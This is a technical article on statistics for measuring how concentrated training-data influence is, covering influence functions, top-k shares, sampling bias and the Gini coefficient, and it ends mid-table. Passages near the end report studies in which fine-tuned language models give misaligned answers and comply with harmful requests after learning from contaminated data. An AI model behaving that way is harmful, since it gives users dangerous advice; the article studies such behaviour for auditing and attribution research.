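# Statistics for measuring how concentrated training-data influence is across documents

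## Influence scores and what it means for them to be concentrated

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples in its training set. An attribution method takes a query, which is one output or behaviour of the trained model, and scores each training document by how much it pushed the model towards that output or behaviour. For a language model, there can be millions of these influence scores. Concentration statistics condense them into a few figures that measure how unevenly the documents contributed.

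A model that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine may have learned this from fifty documents, each responsible for about 2 per cent of the effect, or from fifty thousand, each responsible for about 0.002 per cent. An auditor can read fifty documents, find out who wrote them and leave them out of the next training run. Fifty thousand are too many to read, and leaving out any fifty of them would change the behaviour very little. Real lists of influence scores usually fall between these cases, with a few high-scoring documents and many low-scoring ones.

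### The influence score

An influence score estimates how much a chosen model output would change if the developers added one document to the training set, or gave it more weight. Training the model twice, with and without the document, would measure the change directly, but takes too much compute to be practical. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution, ran this test for just fifty training examples on GPT2-small, a very small language model by present standards. For each of fifty random seeds, it trained one model on the full training set and fifty models that each lacked one example, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

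Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, replace the retraining with a derivative. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L over N documents. If one document z receives an extra weight ε, the best parameters move to

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta).$$

The influence of z on an output f is the rate at which f changes as ε moves away from zero:

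$$I_f(z)=-\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

The last factor, with the minus sign, is the direction in which the document pushes the parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and multiplying by its inverse allows more movement in directions where the loss is flat. The first factor converts the change in the parameters into a change in the output. Adding a weight of 1/N is equivalent to adding another copy of the document, and adding −1/N is equivalent to removing it, so the two effects are equal and opposite to first order.

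An influence score has the same unit as the output being measured. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses the log-probability of a completion given its prompt. A score of 1 then means that one more copy of the training sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms), which multiplies its probability by e, or about 2.7. For the eight queries plotted in the paper, no sequence scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The completions contained much more than 1 nat of information, so Grosse and colleagues inferred that the model had learned them from many sequences together.

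The units of an influence score depend on the output being measured. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), the query can be a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait such as "evil", and the score estimates a change in activation along that direction. A score is negative when a document pushes the model away from the behaviour.

### Why scores can be summed

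A share is a part of a total, so the scores have to add up to something. In the formula above they do. Suppose every document in a group S receives the same small extra weight. The gradient of the group's loss is the sum of its members' gradients, and the same two factors, ∇f and the inverse of H, multiply each of them:

$$I_f(S)=-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L(z_i)=\sum_{i\in S}I_f(z_i).$$

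*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) states this additivity for changes in a test prediction or test loss. The paper notes an exception for the loss on the removed points themselves, where the measured quantity changes with the group. Additivity comes from the first-order approximation, so the effects of actual retraining need not be additive, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out.

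Some attribution methods take additivity as a premise. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, estimate the effects of whole subsets of the training data and work back from these to individual scores. They write F_x(A) for the model's loss on a test example x after training on the subset A, and define the effect of A within the full training set S as

$$\delta_x(A)=F_x(S)-F_x(S\setminus A).$$

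Their Assumption 1 is that there is a vector w(x), with one entry per training example, such that for every A ⊆ S

$$\delta_x(A)\approx\sum_{z_i\in A}w_i(x).$$

Since this is a difference in loss, a helpful document has a negative weight in the formula, and an analyst must flip the sign before comparing it with a score on log-probability. The assumption is strong because it must hold for every subset, including both a random tenth of the corpus and a block of a hundred copies of the same page. Dagli and colleagues found that it held well in ordinary pretraining and instruction tuning, but warn that it may fail under extreme distribution shifts or in strongly non-convex cases of memorisation.

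Adding up the scores of individual documents can misestimate their combined effect when the documents are near-duplicates. Two almost identical documents can each have a high score, yet adding both does little more than adding one, so the sum overstates the gain. For removal, the sum understates the effect. If one page of a large cluster is removed, the model still learns the same thing from the others, so each page may have a low score even though removing the whole cluster would change the model a great deal.

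Heo and colleagues add a correction for this by expanding the output to second order:

$$\frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S,$$

where u_S is the sum of the parameter shifts for the group's members and H_f is the Hessian of the output. The term splits into one contribution for each pair of documents. When the output is a loss that curves upwards, the contribution is positive for two documents that shift the model in similar ways. For a group of near-copies it grows faster than the size of the group, while the plain sum grows only in proportion. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) contains a related derivation, in which the higher-order effect of a group is a weighted sum and members closer to the overall group effect carry more weight.

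### Tests of group effects

Koh and colleagues tried to make the approximation fail. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each, with between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training points. Some groups shared a feature value or formed a cluster, and others consisted of points with large influence on the same test case. They retrained without each group and compared the actual change with the summed scores. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, lay between 0.89 and 0.99. However, the summed scores were often far from the actual changes, and mostly too small. The paper also gives theoretical counterexamples, so such accurate ranking is not guaranteed on other datasets.

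Later tests covered neural networks. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) drew groups at random and found that summed influence ranked their effects accurately but predicted the size of those effects less well. Their reference values came from the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), not from retraining. The PBRF is the result of re-optimising a trained model with a changed weight on some data, under a penalty for moving away from its original outputs and parameters. Rescaling each group's sum by one fitted coefficient brought the predictions closer to the reference values in all three settings. The median R², which is 1 when the two coincide, was then 0.891 for a logistic regression with 30 per cent of the data removed and 0.965 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, with 1 per cent removed. The plain sums scored lower. *MAGIC* (2025) reports near-perfect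 predictions of the effect of removing random training data, in settings that include fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B.

Summed influence predicted retraining results less well for groups of similar examples. Heo and colleagues chose such groups for six combinations of dataset and model. The correlation between summed influence and retraining results was strong on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and close to zero on the harder combinations. Adding their interaction term raised the correlation by up to 0.67.

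This matters for concentration because the most influential examples tend to resemble one another, as Heo and colleagues note, so the sum over the top hundred documents is the least reliable kind. Shares stay correct if every score is half of what it should be, but not if the scores are too low for one cluster and about right elsewhere.

The evidence is thinner for language model pretraining. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data, sum the individual influence scores in each subset, and compute the Spearman correlation between these sums and the models' actual outputs. Dagli and colleagues did this for models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, using 500 test queries. Their own method had the highest average correlation at every size, between 0.158 and 0.179.

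A figure that low could mean that the individual scores are poor or that the effects do not add, and the test cannot distinguish the two. There is some evidence for each. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports small retraining experiments in which one nonlinear predictor reached a correlation of 0.738 when it predicted subset effects directly but 0.386 when its individual scores were summed, so interactions accounted for much of the loss. The *MAGIC* result suggests that well-computed scores add up well when the deletions are random and the training run is modest. Shares computed from pretraining scores are therefore best treated as shares of estimated influence, which is only weakly linked to what retraining would show.

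### Shares, the Lorenz curve and the survival function

A set of ten documents is enough to show the basic constructions. Their scores, from the largest down, are 40, 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, in arbitrary units. The total is 100. A document's share is its score divided by the total,

$$p_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j},$$

so the first document has a share of 0.40 and the last a share of 0.02.

| Rank | Score | Share | Lorenz curve (cumulative share, smallest first) | Survival function at this score |
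|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40% | 100% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 10% | 40% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 8% | 30% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6% | 22% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5% | 16% | 0.6 |
| 7 | 4 | 4% | 11% | 0.7 |
| 8 | 3 | 3% | 7% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 2 | 2% | 4% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 2% | 2% | 1.0 |

The Lorenz curve plots the cumulative share of influence against the cumulative fraction of documents, this time sorted from lowest score to highest. In the ten-document example, the five lowest-scoring documents account for 16 per cent of the influence, the lowest eight for 40 per cent and the lowest nine for 60 per cent. If all the scores were equal, the curve would be a straight diagonal, called the line of equality. The further the curve falls below that line, the more unequal the scores.

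The survival function is the fraction of scores at or above a given value. At a value of 10 it is 0.3 here, because three of the ten documents score 10 or more. It is the same as the complementary cumulative distribution function, except possibly in how it counts scores equal to the given value. Unlike the Lorenz curve, it keeps the original unit. Multiplying all ten scores by a thousand leaves every share and the Lorenz curve unchanged, but stretches the survival function horizontally by a factor of a thousand. The argument that Grosse and colleagues drew from the absence of scores above 1 therefore needs the raw scores and can't be made with any statistic computed from shares.

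### What counts as a document, and how many have a score

All of these quantities depend on the unit of counting. Suppose the top document in the example is a long report, and the software splits it into four chunks that score 10 each. The list now has thirteen entries and the total is still 100, but the largest share has fallen from 40 to 20 per cent, although the model is the same. Pretraining pipelines commonly cut text into fixed-length sequences. A book of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) fills about 195 sequences of 512 tokens, and its influence is spread over all of them.

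Length also affects a document's score through the way token losses are combined. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes gradient-based methods as scoring a document through its mean loss per token, while Grosse and colleagues use the sum over tokens. If one document is twice as long as another and equally relevant throughout, its score is twice as high under the sum but the same under the mean. *Elucidating the Design Space* then computes document scores from only the highest-scoring tokens, so the scores of a document's chunks need not add up to the score of the whole.

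The size and selection of the scored set matter just as much. If the set consists of fifty documents with equal scores, the Lorenz curve follows the line of equality. If the same fifty are part of a set of ten million documents whose other scores are all zero, the curve stays at zero until the last 0.0005 per cent of documents. Kowal and colleagues can score and rank every example when they work with a fine-tuning set. The largest setting of Dagli and colleagues has about 11.4 million training examples, each with an entry in the vector of scores. Commercial pretraining corpora are far too large for this, so researchers score a sample.

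The best-known measurements of concentration come from such a sample. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied four language models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The Hessian of a model this size is too large to invert, so they replaced it with the better-behaved Gauss-Newton Hessian, which they approximated using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats each layer's parameter matrices separately, represents the curvature of each with two much smaller matrices, and then corrects the eigenvalues using actual gradients. The scores cover only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron blocks, which make up most of the model, and not those in the attention layers.

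Their unit is a 512-token sequence from the pretraining distribution. Computing a gradient for every sequence in the corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining, so they tried two shortcuts. First, they kept only the 10,000 sequences with the greatest word overlap with the query. This avoids most of the computation but, by their own account, biases the results considerably, and it removes nearly all the low scores that a total should include. Second, they scanned unfiltered text and reused each gradient for many queries. They fitted the tail of the score distribution on a scan of 5 million sequences and scanned at least 10 million for their later experiments.

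Even 10 million sequences are only a fraction of the corpus, and Grosse and colleagues think they probably missed some more influential than any they found. The ten highest scores in the scan therefore cannot stand in for the ten highest in the corpus, although the top 1 per cent of an unfiltered sample can stand in for the corpus's top 1 per cent. The models were also only pretrained, while many of the queries came from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant. The scores therefore bear on how a response entered the model's initial repertoire, but they do not explain why the finished assistant chose it.

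## The share of influence held by the top documents

Top-k influence mass is the share of the total held by the k highest-scoring documents. With the scores sorted from the largest down, so that s₍₁₎ is the highest, it is

$$M_k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_{(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j}.$$

In the ten-document example, the top document holds 40 per cent of the influence, and the top three hold 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 per cent.

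Real lists also contain negative scores, which the studies below leave out of the total. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula with the sum of the positive scores as the denominator, although it scores the vocabulary tokens affected by a feature inside a model rather than training documents.

### Fixed counts and fixed percentages

An analyst can set k as a count, such as the top ten documents, or as a percentage of the corpus, such as the top 1 per cent. With a percentage, the analyst can read the top documents' share off the Lorenz curve. If L(x) is the share of influence held by the lowest-scoring fraction x of documents, the top fraction q holds 1 − L(1 − q). In the example, the lowest seven documents hold 30 per cent of the influence, so the top 30 per cent of documents hold 70 per cent.

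The two forms give the same information for a single corpus but behave differently when the corpus grows. The table shows the ten-document example and two ways of enlarging it to a hundred documents.

| Corpus | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten original documents | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| The ten documents and 90 more that score zero | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| 100 documents, with each original score occurring ten times | 4% | 12% | 40% |

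Adding irrelevant documents raises the fixed-percentage share but doesn't change the fixed-count shares. If the corpus instead grows tenfold with documents of the same kind, the percentage share stays at 40 per cent, while the top document's share falls to a tenth of what it was. A real corpus grows in both ways at once, so neither kind of share can be safely compared between a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples, where the top 1 per cent is 60 documents, and a scan of ten million pretraining sequences, where it is 100,000.

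### The top 1 per cent in a pretraining scan

Grosse and colleagues measured the percentage form on their 22-billion-parameter model. The top 1 per cent of the scanned sequences held between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If all sequences had scored equally, the top 1 per cent would have held 1 per cent, so the average sequence in this group scored 12 to 52 times the overall average. Grosse and colleagues call the measure very crude and suspect that it understates the concentration, because leaving out the negative scores may inflate the total.

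This is compatible with the absence of any score above 1 nat in the eight queries that the paper plots, because 1 per cent of a scan is a large number of sequences. The plotted scores come from the 52-billion-parameter model, but the difference in models is not needed to explain the results.

Grosse and colleagues report that the top 1 per cent of sequences held 12 to 52 per cent of the influence, depending on the query, but they do not specify which of their scans produced these figures. The top 1 per cent is about 50,000 sequences if it was the scan of 5 million, and 100,000 or more if it was the later scan of at least 10 million. Even for the most concentrated query, the average sequence in this group held only about 0.001 per cent of the influence if the group had 50,000 members, and about 0.0005 per cent if it had 100,000.

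The individual scores were also small in absolute terms. When asked about a trade between its helpfulness and its harmlessness, an AI assistant answered in about a hundred words. The most influential sequence that Grosse and colleagues show for the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.126, which means that one more copy of it would make that exact answer about 13 per cent more probable. For a sentence-completion query about how inflation is measured, the corresponding score was 0.055, or about 6 per cent.

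Anthropic wrote in *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, that "a small fraction of training data makes up most of the influence" but that the influence is "still diffuse". If the small fraction is 1 per cent, "most" is true only for queries near the top of the measured range. For the query whose top 1 per cent of sequences held 12 per cent of the positive influence, the other 99 per cent held 88 per cent.

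### Relative share and absolute size

A top share doesn't show how large the total influence is, which matters when comparing queries. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compares queries to find out whether language models answer reasoning questions differently from factual ones. It scores the influence of 5 million pretraining documents, each 512 tokens long, on the answers of two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and worked step by step through 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line through two points.

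Raw scores are a poor basis for this comparison, because a long chain of working has more log-probability to change than a one-line fact. Ruis and colleagues therefore divided every score by the information content of the completion,

$$\mathbb{I}(y_c)=-\log p(y_c\mid y_p),$$

where y_p is the prompt, y_c is the completion and p is the probability that the model assigns to it. The result is the change in log-probability per nat of information. A document with a score of 0.1 contributes 0.05 per nat to a completion of 2 nats, but only 0.005 per nat to a completion of 20 nats.

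Normalising by information content divides the influence of every document scored on a query by the same number. This makes absolute sizes comparable between queries but does not change top-k influence mass, because the divisor cancels out of every share.

For the 35-billion-parameter model, the top documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning questions than on factual ones, at every part of the ranking, yet they held a larger percentage of the positive total for reasoning questions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the top 5 per cent of documents hold 25 per cent of a total of 4 for a reasoning question and 20 per cent of a total of 10 for a factual question. The reasoning question has the higher share, but its top documents contribute only 1 unit of influence, compared with 2 for the factual question. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the model relies less on its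 top documents when it reasons, which the absolute figures support. The shares alone would suggest that it relies on them more.

They caution that the difference in shares may be noise. The reasoning question whose scores fell most steeply was about the slope of a line, but its top document was a page about a 1946 lunar eclipse, with no visible connection to the question. For the smaller model, the difference disappeared when they compared all the reasoning questions with all the factual ones. If the difference is real, they suggest, the reason may be that a model needs to see a fact many times before it memorises it, which would spread the influence for factual questions over more documents.

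Ruis and colleagues also report that the top 5 per cent of positively scored documents typically hold about 20 per cent of the positive influence. The top 1 per cent must therefore hold less than 20 per cent, which is in the lower part of the range that Grosse and colleagues found, or below it. The two studies used different models, corpora and queries, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

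### Choosing k

The choice of k can decide which of two queries looks more concentrated. Suppose a second list of ten documents has scores of 30, 28, 27 and 3, followed by six scores of 2, for the same total of 100. At k = 1 the original list is more concentrated, because its top document holds 40 per cent of the total and the new list's holds 30 per cent. At k = 3 the new list is more concentrated, with 85 per cent against 70 per cent.

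Plotting M_k for every k avoids an arbitrary choice of k, and Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. both publish such curves. If one query's curve lies above another's throughout, its influence is more concentrated at every k. If the curves cross, as they do for the two lists here, the ranking of the queries depends on k. Readers can also use the curve to spot a k that someone picked because it gives a striking number.

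If a single figure is needed, k should depend on how the result will be used. An auditor who has time to read a hundred documents needs the share held by the top hundred. An analyst comparing several queries on the same scan can use any percentage, as long as they fix it beforehand.

Many studies examine the top few documents without computing their share of influence. *Small edits, large models* (2026) ranks 236 training documents by their influence on 80 queries about animal welfare. Half of the documents were Wikipedia edits from animal-welfare advocacy. In each of five training runs with different document orders, the ten most influential documents were all such edits, although their ranking within the top ten varied somewhat. On general queries, the edits filled about half of the top ten, as expected by chance. These results are good evidence of which documents matter, but they don't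 show how concentrated the influence is. Ten of 236 documents would hold 4.2 per cent of the influence if all scores were equal, and the same ten could rank highest whether they held 5 per cent of the total or 95 per cent.

### Why samples understate the top share

All the pretraining shares above come from samples. When a few documents have extremely high scores, the top share tends to be lower in a sample than in the full population. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) analyses this problem for the share of wealth held by the richest 1 per cent, and the same mathematics applies to influence scores.

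A power law with a tail exponent of 1.1 has a very heavy tail, in which the fraction of values above x falls in proportion to x to the power −1.1. The top 1 per cent of values in this distribution hold 65.8 per cent of the total, but their share was lower in simulated samples.

| Sample size | Mean share of the top 1% | Median | Standard deviation between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.5% | 36.8% | 16.0 points |
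| 10,000 | 48.6% | 45.8% | 11.8 points |
| 100,000 | 53.9% | 51.6% | 9.3 points |
| 1 million | 58.1% | 55.6% | 8.5 points |
| 10 million | 59.2% | 57.5% | 6.0 points |
| 100 million | 60.7% | 59.4% | 4.6 points |
| True value | 65.8% | | |

Even with 100 million draws, the average estimate is five percentage points too low, partly because the largest values are so rare that most samples contain none of them. The few samples that do contain one make up for this when estimating the sum of the scores, but not when estimating a share. A very large score enters both the numerator and the denominator of the share, so the share rises by less and less as the score grows and cannot exceed 100 per cent.

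In the ten-document example, the top document scores 40 and the other nine total 60, so the top share is 40 per cent. Suppose instead that the top document scores 20 in half of all samples and 60 in the other half, while the other nine still total 60. Its share is then 20/80, or 25 per cent, in one half and 60/120, or 50 per cent, in the other. Its average score is still 40, but its average share falls to 37.5 per cent.

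Taleb and Douady prove that the expected sample share is below the true share at every sample size and approaches it as the sample grows. They also prove that splitting a dataset makes matters worse. Suppose that the two top documents in the example, which together are the top 20 per cent and hold 60 per cent of the influence, fall into the same half when someone splits the list into two sets of five:

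- 40, 20, 4, 3 and 2, with a total of 69
- 10, 8, 6, 5 and 2, with a total of 31

When the list is split in half, the top 20 per cent of each half is a single document, with a share of 58 per cent in one half and 32 per cent in the other. The average weighted by the halves' totals is 50 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the full list. Averaging top shares over the pieces of a large scan therefore gives too low a figure, so the pieces need to be merged and ranked together before the share is calculated.

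Top shares from scans of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. A team that repeats its analysis on ten times as much data from the same corpus should expect a somewhat higher share, even though the model has not changed.

According to Taleb and Douady, the bias shrinks rapidly as the tail exponent rises above 1 and is weak near 2, unless the data mix several exponents. Grosse and colleagues fitted tails with an infinite standard deviation for three of their queries. This requires an exponent of 2 or less, so the bias is a real possibility for those queries. However, the simulated figures can't be used to correct the bias, because they assume a power law over the whole range of values, while Grosse and colleagues fitted only the top 500 sequences. Taleb and Douady recommend estimating the tail first and calculating the share from the fitted distribution.

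### Removing the top documents and retraining

A high top share suggests that a model trained without the top documents would lose much of the behaviour. Several studies have tested such removals, mostly in fine-tuning, where retraining is practical.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2 7B, an open language model that sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. The model had learned this behaviour from 378,341 preference pairs, each consisting of a preferred and a rejected response. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by how closely each one's effect on the model's internal activations matched the unwanted behaviour. When they removed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent, and retrained the model, the rate of harmful responses fell by about 63 per cent, to 2.9 per cent. Their ranking did not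 use influence functions, so the result does not test them.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removed a larger part of the data and saw a much smaller effect. Their subject was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad material starts giving harmful answers on other topics. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to a set of test prompts were misaligned. They then retrained it twelve times for each removal, with different seeds and data orders:

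| Examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Random 20% | almost unchanged |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores contain information, since the three removals had different effects. But the sizes of those effects do not fit the idea that a document's share of influence is its share of the behaviour. The top 20 per cent of documents always hold at least 20 per cent of the positive influence. If the misalignment rate were a sum of individual contributions, removing those documents would cut it by at least a fifth, or 9 points, and removing a random 20 per cent would cut it by about 9 points on average. Removing the top 20 per cent cut the rate by only 5 points, and removing a random 20 per cent left it roughly unchanged.

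The likely explanation is that the examples can replace one another, as near-duplicates can. Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5 per cent of the data, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. When they chose the 5 per cent by score, the misalignment rate ranged from 20 to 60 per cent. A small group of influential examples can thus be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. In the broad OLMo 2 dataset, however, the pairs that rewarded harmful compliance were contamination, and other pairs correctly preferred a refusal. Removing the contaminating pairs therefore probably left fewer substitutes.

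The scores in the career-advice experiment also estimate changes in the log-probabilities of answers, and the misalignment rate need not change in proportion to them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

Other experiments remove a fixed number of training examples. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, plants false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. It then removes the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and retrains the model. The retrained model repeated the false facts less often when an attribution method chose the examples than when a simpler baseline did.

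A removal test at a single k has the same weakness as a top share at a single k. The protocol in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) avoids this by removing the top 50, 100 and so on up to 300 blocks of text, retraining GPT-2 each time, and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of blocks at random. An analyst can compare the resulting curve over k with the curve of top-k influence mass. Where the influence mass rises steeply but the loss of accuracy stays close to the random control, the rest of the data can replace the top documents despite their high scores.

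## The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient summarizes the whole Lorenz curve in one number, so the analyst does not have to choose a k. It is 0 when all documents have equal scores and close to 1 when one document out of very many has all the influence. A serious weakness is that, on a corpus of millions of documents, it can be almost the same whether fifty documents contribute or five thousand.

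### Pairs, ranks and the Lorenz curve

Suppose someone draws two documents at random and notes the absolute difference between their scores. The Gini coefficient is the average of this difference over all possible draws, divided by twice the average score. For n documents with scores s₁ to sₙ, none of them negative, it is

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|s_i-s_j|}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i}.$$

The ten-document example has 100 ordered pairs, including the ten in which a document is paired with itself. The absolute differences in score add up to 1,032, an average of 10.32 per pair. The average score is 10, so G = 10.32/(2 × 10) = 0.516.

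For 5 million documents, the double sum has 25 trillion terms. Sorting the scores avoids this. Write a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ … ≤ aₙ for the scores from lowest to highest and T for their total. The same coefficient is then, in the form used by Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*,

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{a_k}{T}\cdot\frac{n-k+\tfrac12}{n}.$$

The two formulas agree because the document at rank k scores higher than k − 1 of the other documents and lower than the remaining n − k. The sum of pairwise differences therefore adds its score k − 1 times and subtracts it n − k times.

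In the sorted formula, each share has a weight that depends only on its rank. With ten documents, the weights run from 0.95 for the lowest score to 0.05 for the highest. The weighted shares in the example add up to 0.242, so the Gini coefficient is again 1 − 2 × 0.242 = 0.516.

The area under the Lorenz curve is 0.242. The share of the document at rank k raises the curve by its full amount over the n − k later steps and by half that amount, on average, over its own step. It therefore adds the share times (n − k + ½)/n to the area, which is why the formula uses that weight. The area under the line of equality is 0.5, so the area between the line and the curve is 0.258, and G is twice that.

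Some formulas divide by n − 1 where the ones above divide by n. *Gini estimation under infinite variance* (Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo, 2017) uses this version, which gives 0.573 for the ten documents. Its maximum is 1, whereas the maximum of the version with n is 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten documents. The difference is negligible for more than a few thousand documents. Negative scores are a larger problem because they can push the coefficient above 1.

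In the previous section, whether the second list (30, 28, 27, 3 and six scores of 2) ranked as more concentrated than the original list depended on k. The second list has a Gini coefficient of 0.562, against 0.516 for the original, so it is more unequal by this measure. That ranking depends on the weights in the sorted formula, and an auditor who cares about the single most influential document would still rank the original as more concentrated.

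### Saturation on large corpora

Suppose that m of n documents contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing. The Lorenz curve stays at zero until it reaches the contributors and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with base m/n and height 1, so

$$G=1-2\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{m}{n}=1-\frac{m}{n}.$$

For a corpus of 5 million documents, the results are as follows.

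| Contributing documents | Share of each | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 0.99999 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.999 |
| 50,000 | 0.002% | 0.99 |
| 500,000 | 0.0002% | 0.9 |

The coefficient differs by only 0.01 between 50 and 50,000 contributors, and it rounds to 1.00 for both 50 and 5,000. With 50,000 contributors it is 0.99, which suggests extreme concentration even though no document holds more than 0.002 per cent of the influence.

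This is because the Gini coefficient weights each document's influence by its rank. Suppose the top document in this corpus has a share of total influence 10 percentage points larger than any other document's, and this surplus is then spread evenly over the top thousand documents. The top-1 share falls by almost 10 percentage points. But the surplus moves down only about 500 ranks on average, out of 5 million, so the Gini coefficient falls by about 0.00002.

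The coefficient depends as much on the size of the corpus as on the number of contributors. If 50 documents contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the coefficient is 0.9 in a fine-tuning set of 500 documents, 0.99 in a set of 5,000 and 0.99999 in a scan of 5 million. A higher coefficient for pretraining than for fine-tuning is therefore no evidence that fewer documents matter in pretraining.

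A large corpus does not always produce a coefficient near 1. Suppose that the top fraction q of documents holds a share M of the influence, with equal scores inside the top group and equal scores among the rest. The coefficient is then

$$G=M-q.$$

If 50 documents out of 5 million hold half the influence, and influence is spread equally within each group, G is 0.49999. Any inequality within either group lowers the Lorenz curve and raises G, so M − q, the top group's share of influence minus its share of documents, is the lowest Gini coefficient possible for a given top share.

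A published top share gives a lower limit on the Gini coefficient. In the scan by Grosse and colleagues, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the positive influence, depending on the query. If negative scores are counted as zero, the Gini coefficient was at least 0.11 for the least concentrated query and at least 0.51 for the most concentrated. The actual values could be far higher, because these limits assume equal scores within the top 1 per cent and equal scores within the rest.

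The coefficient thus depends heavily on how an attribution method scores the millions of documents that have little influence. A method that gives each of them a small positive score, even if the score is only noise, produces a lower coefficient than a method that gives them all a score of zero.

### The effect of exact zeros

The contribution of the zeros can be separated from the rest. Let z be the fraction of documents with a score of exactly zero, and let G′ be the Gini coefficient of the non-zero scores alone. The Lorenz curve for all documents is flat over the first fraction z. After that it has the same shape as the curve for the non-zero documents, squeezed into a width of 1 − z. If A′ is the area under the curve for the non-zero documents, the area under the full curve is (1 − z)A′. Since G′ = 1 − 2A′,

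$$G=1-2(1-z)A'=1-(1-z)(1-G')=z+(1-z)\,G'.$$

Adding 90 documents with a score of zero to the ten-document example makes z = 0.9, so the coefficient rises from 0.516 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.516 = 0.952. Repeating each of the ten scores ten times instead leaves the coefficient at 0.516. Hurley and Rickard consider both properties desirable in a measure of sparsity, and of the fifteen measures they compare, only the Gini coefficient meets all six of their criteria. For influence scores, the response to zeros also has a drawback, because the number of irrelevant documents in a scan is partly the researcher's choice.

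G′ cannot be negative, so G is always at least z. If 68 per cent of the scores are zero, G is at least 0.68, however evenly the other documents share the influence.

Zeros also set a lower limit on the share held by the top documents. The top fraction q of all documents makes up a fraction q/(1 − z) of the non-zero documents, and the highest-scoring part of a group always holds at least its proportional share. When q is smaller than 1 − z, it follows that

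$$M_q\ge\frac{q}{1-z}.$$

A paper that reports both z and G′ lets readers see how much of the coefficient comes from the zeros. If it reports z and G, readers can calculate G′ as (G − z)/(1 − z).

### Gini coefficients from STRIDE

In June 2026, Dagli and colleagues published Gini coefficients for eight combinations of model and dataset. They applied the pairwise formula to the absolute values of the scores of all n training examples. The pretraining rows cover language models of four sizes. The fine-tuning rows cover Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with four datasets. FLAN, Alpaca and Tulu contain instructions with answers, and SafeRLHF contains answers to harmful and harmless questions.

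| Model or dataset | Median number of non-zero scores per query | Gini coefficient | Fraction of zeros | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 286M parameters | 54 | 0.9883 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Pretraining, 537M | 53 | 0.9946 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Pretraining, 897M | 56 | 0.9969 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Pretraining, 1.38B | 56 | 0.9982 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| FLAN | 32,873 | 0.7964 | 0.6653 | 0.8153 |
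| Alpaca | 16,732 | 0.8895 | 0.6768 | 0.8973 |
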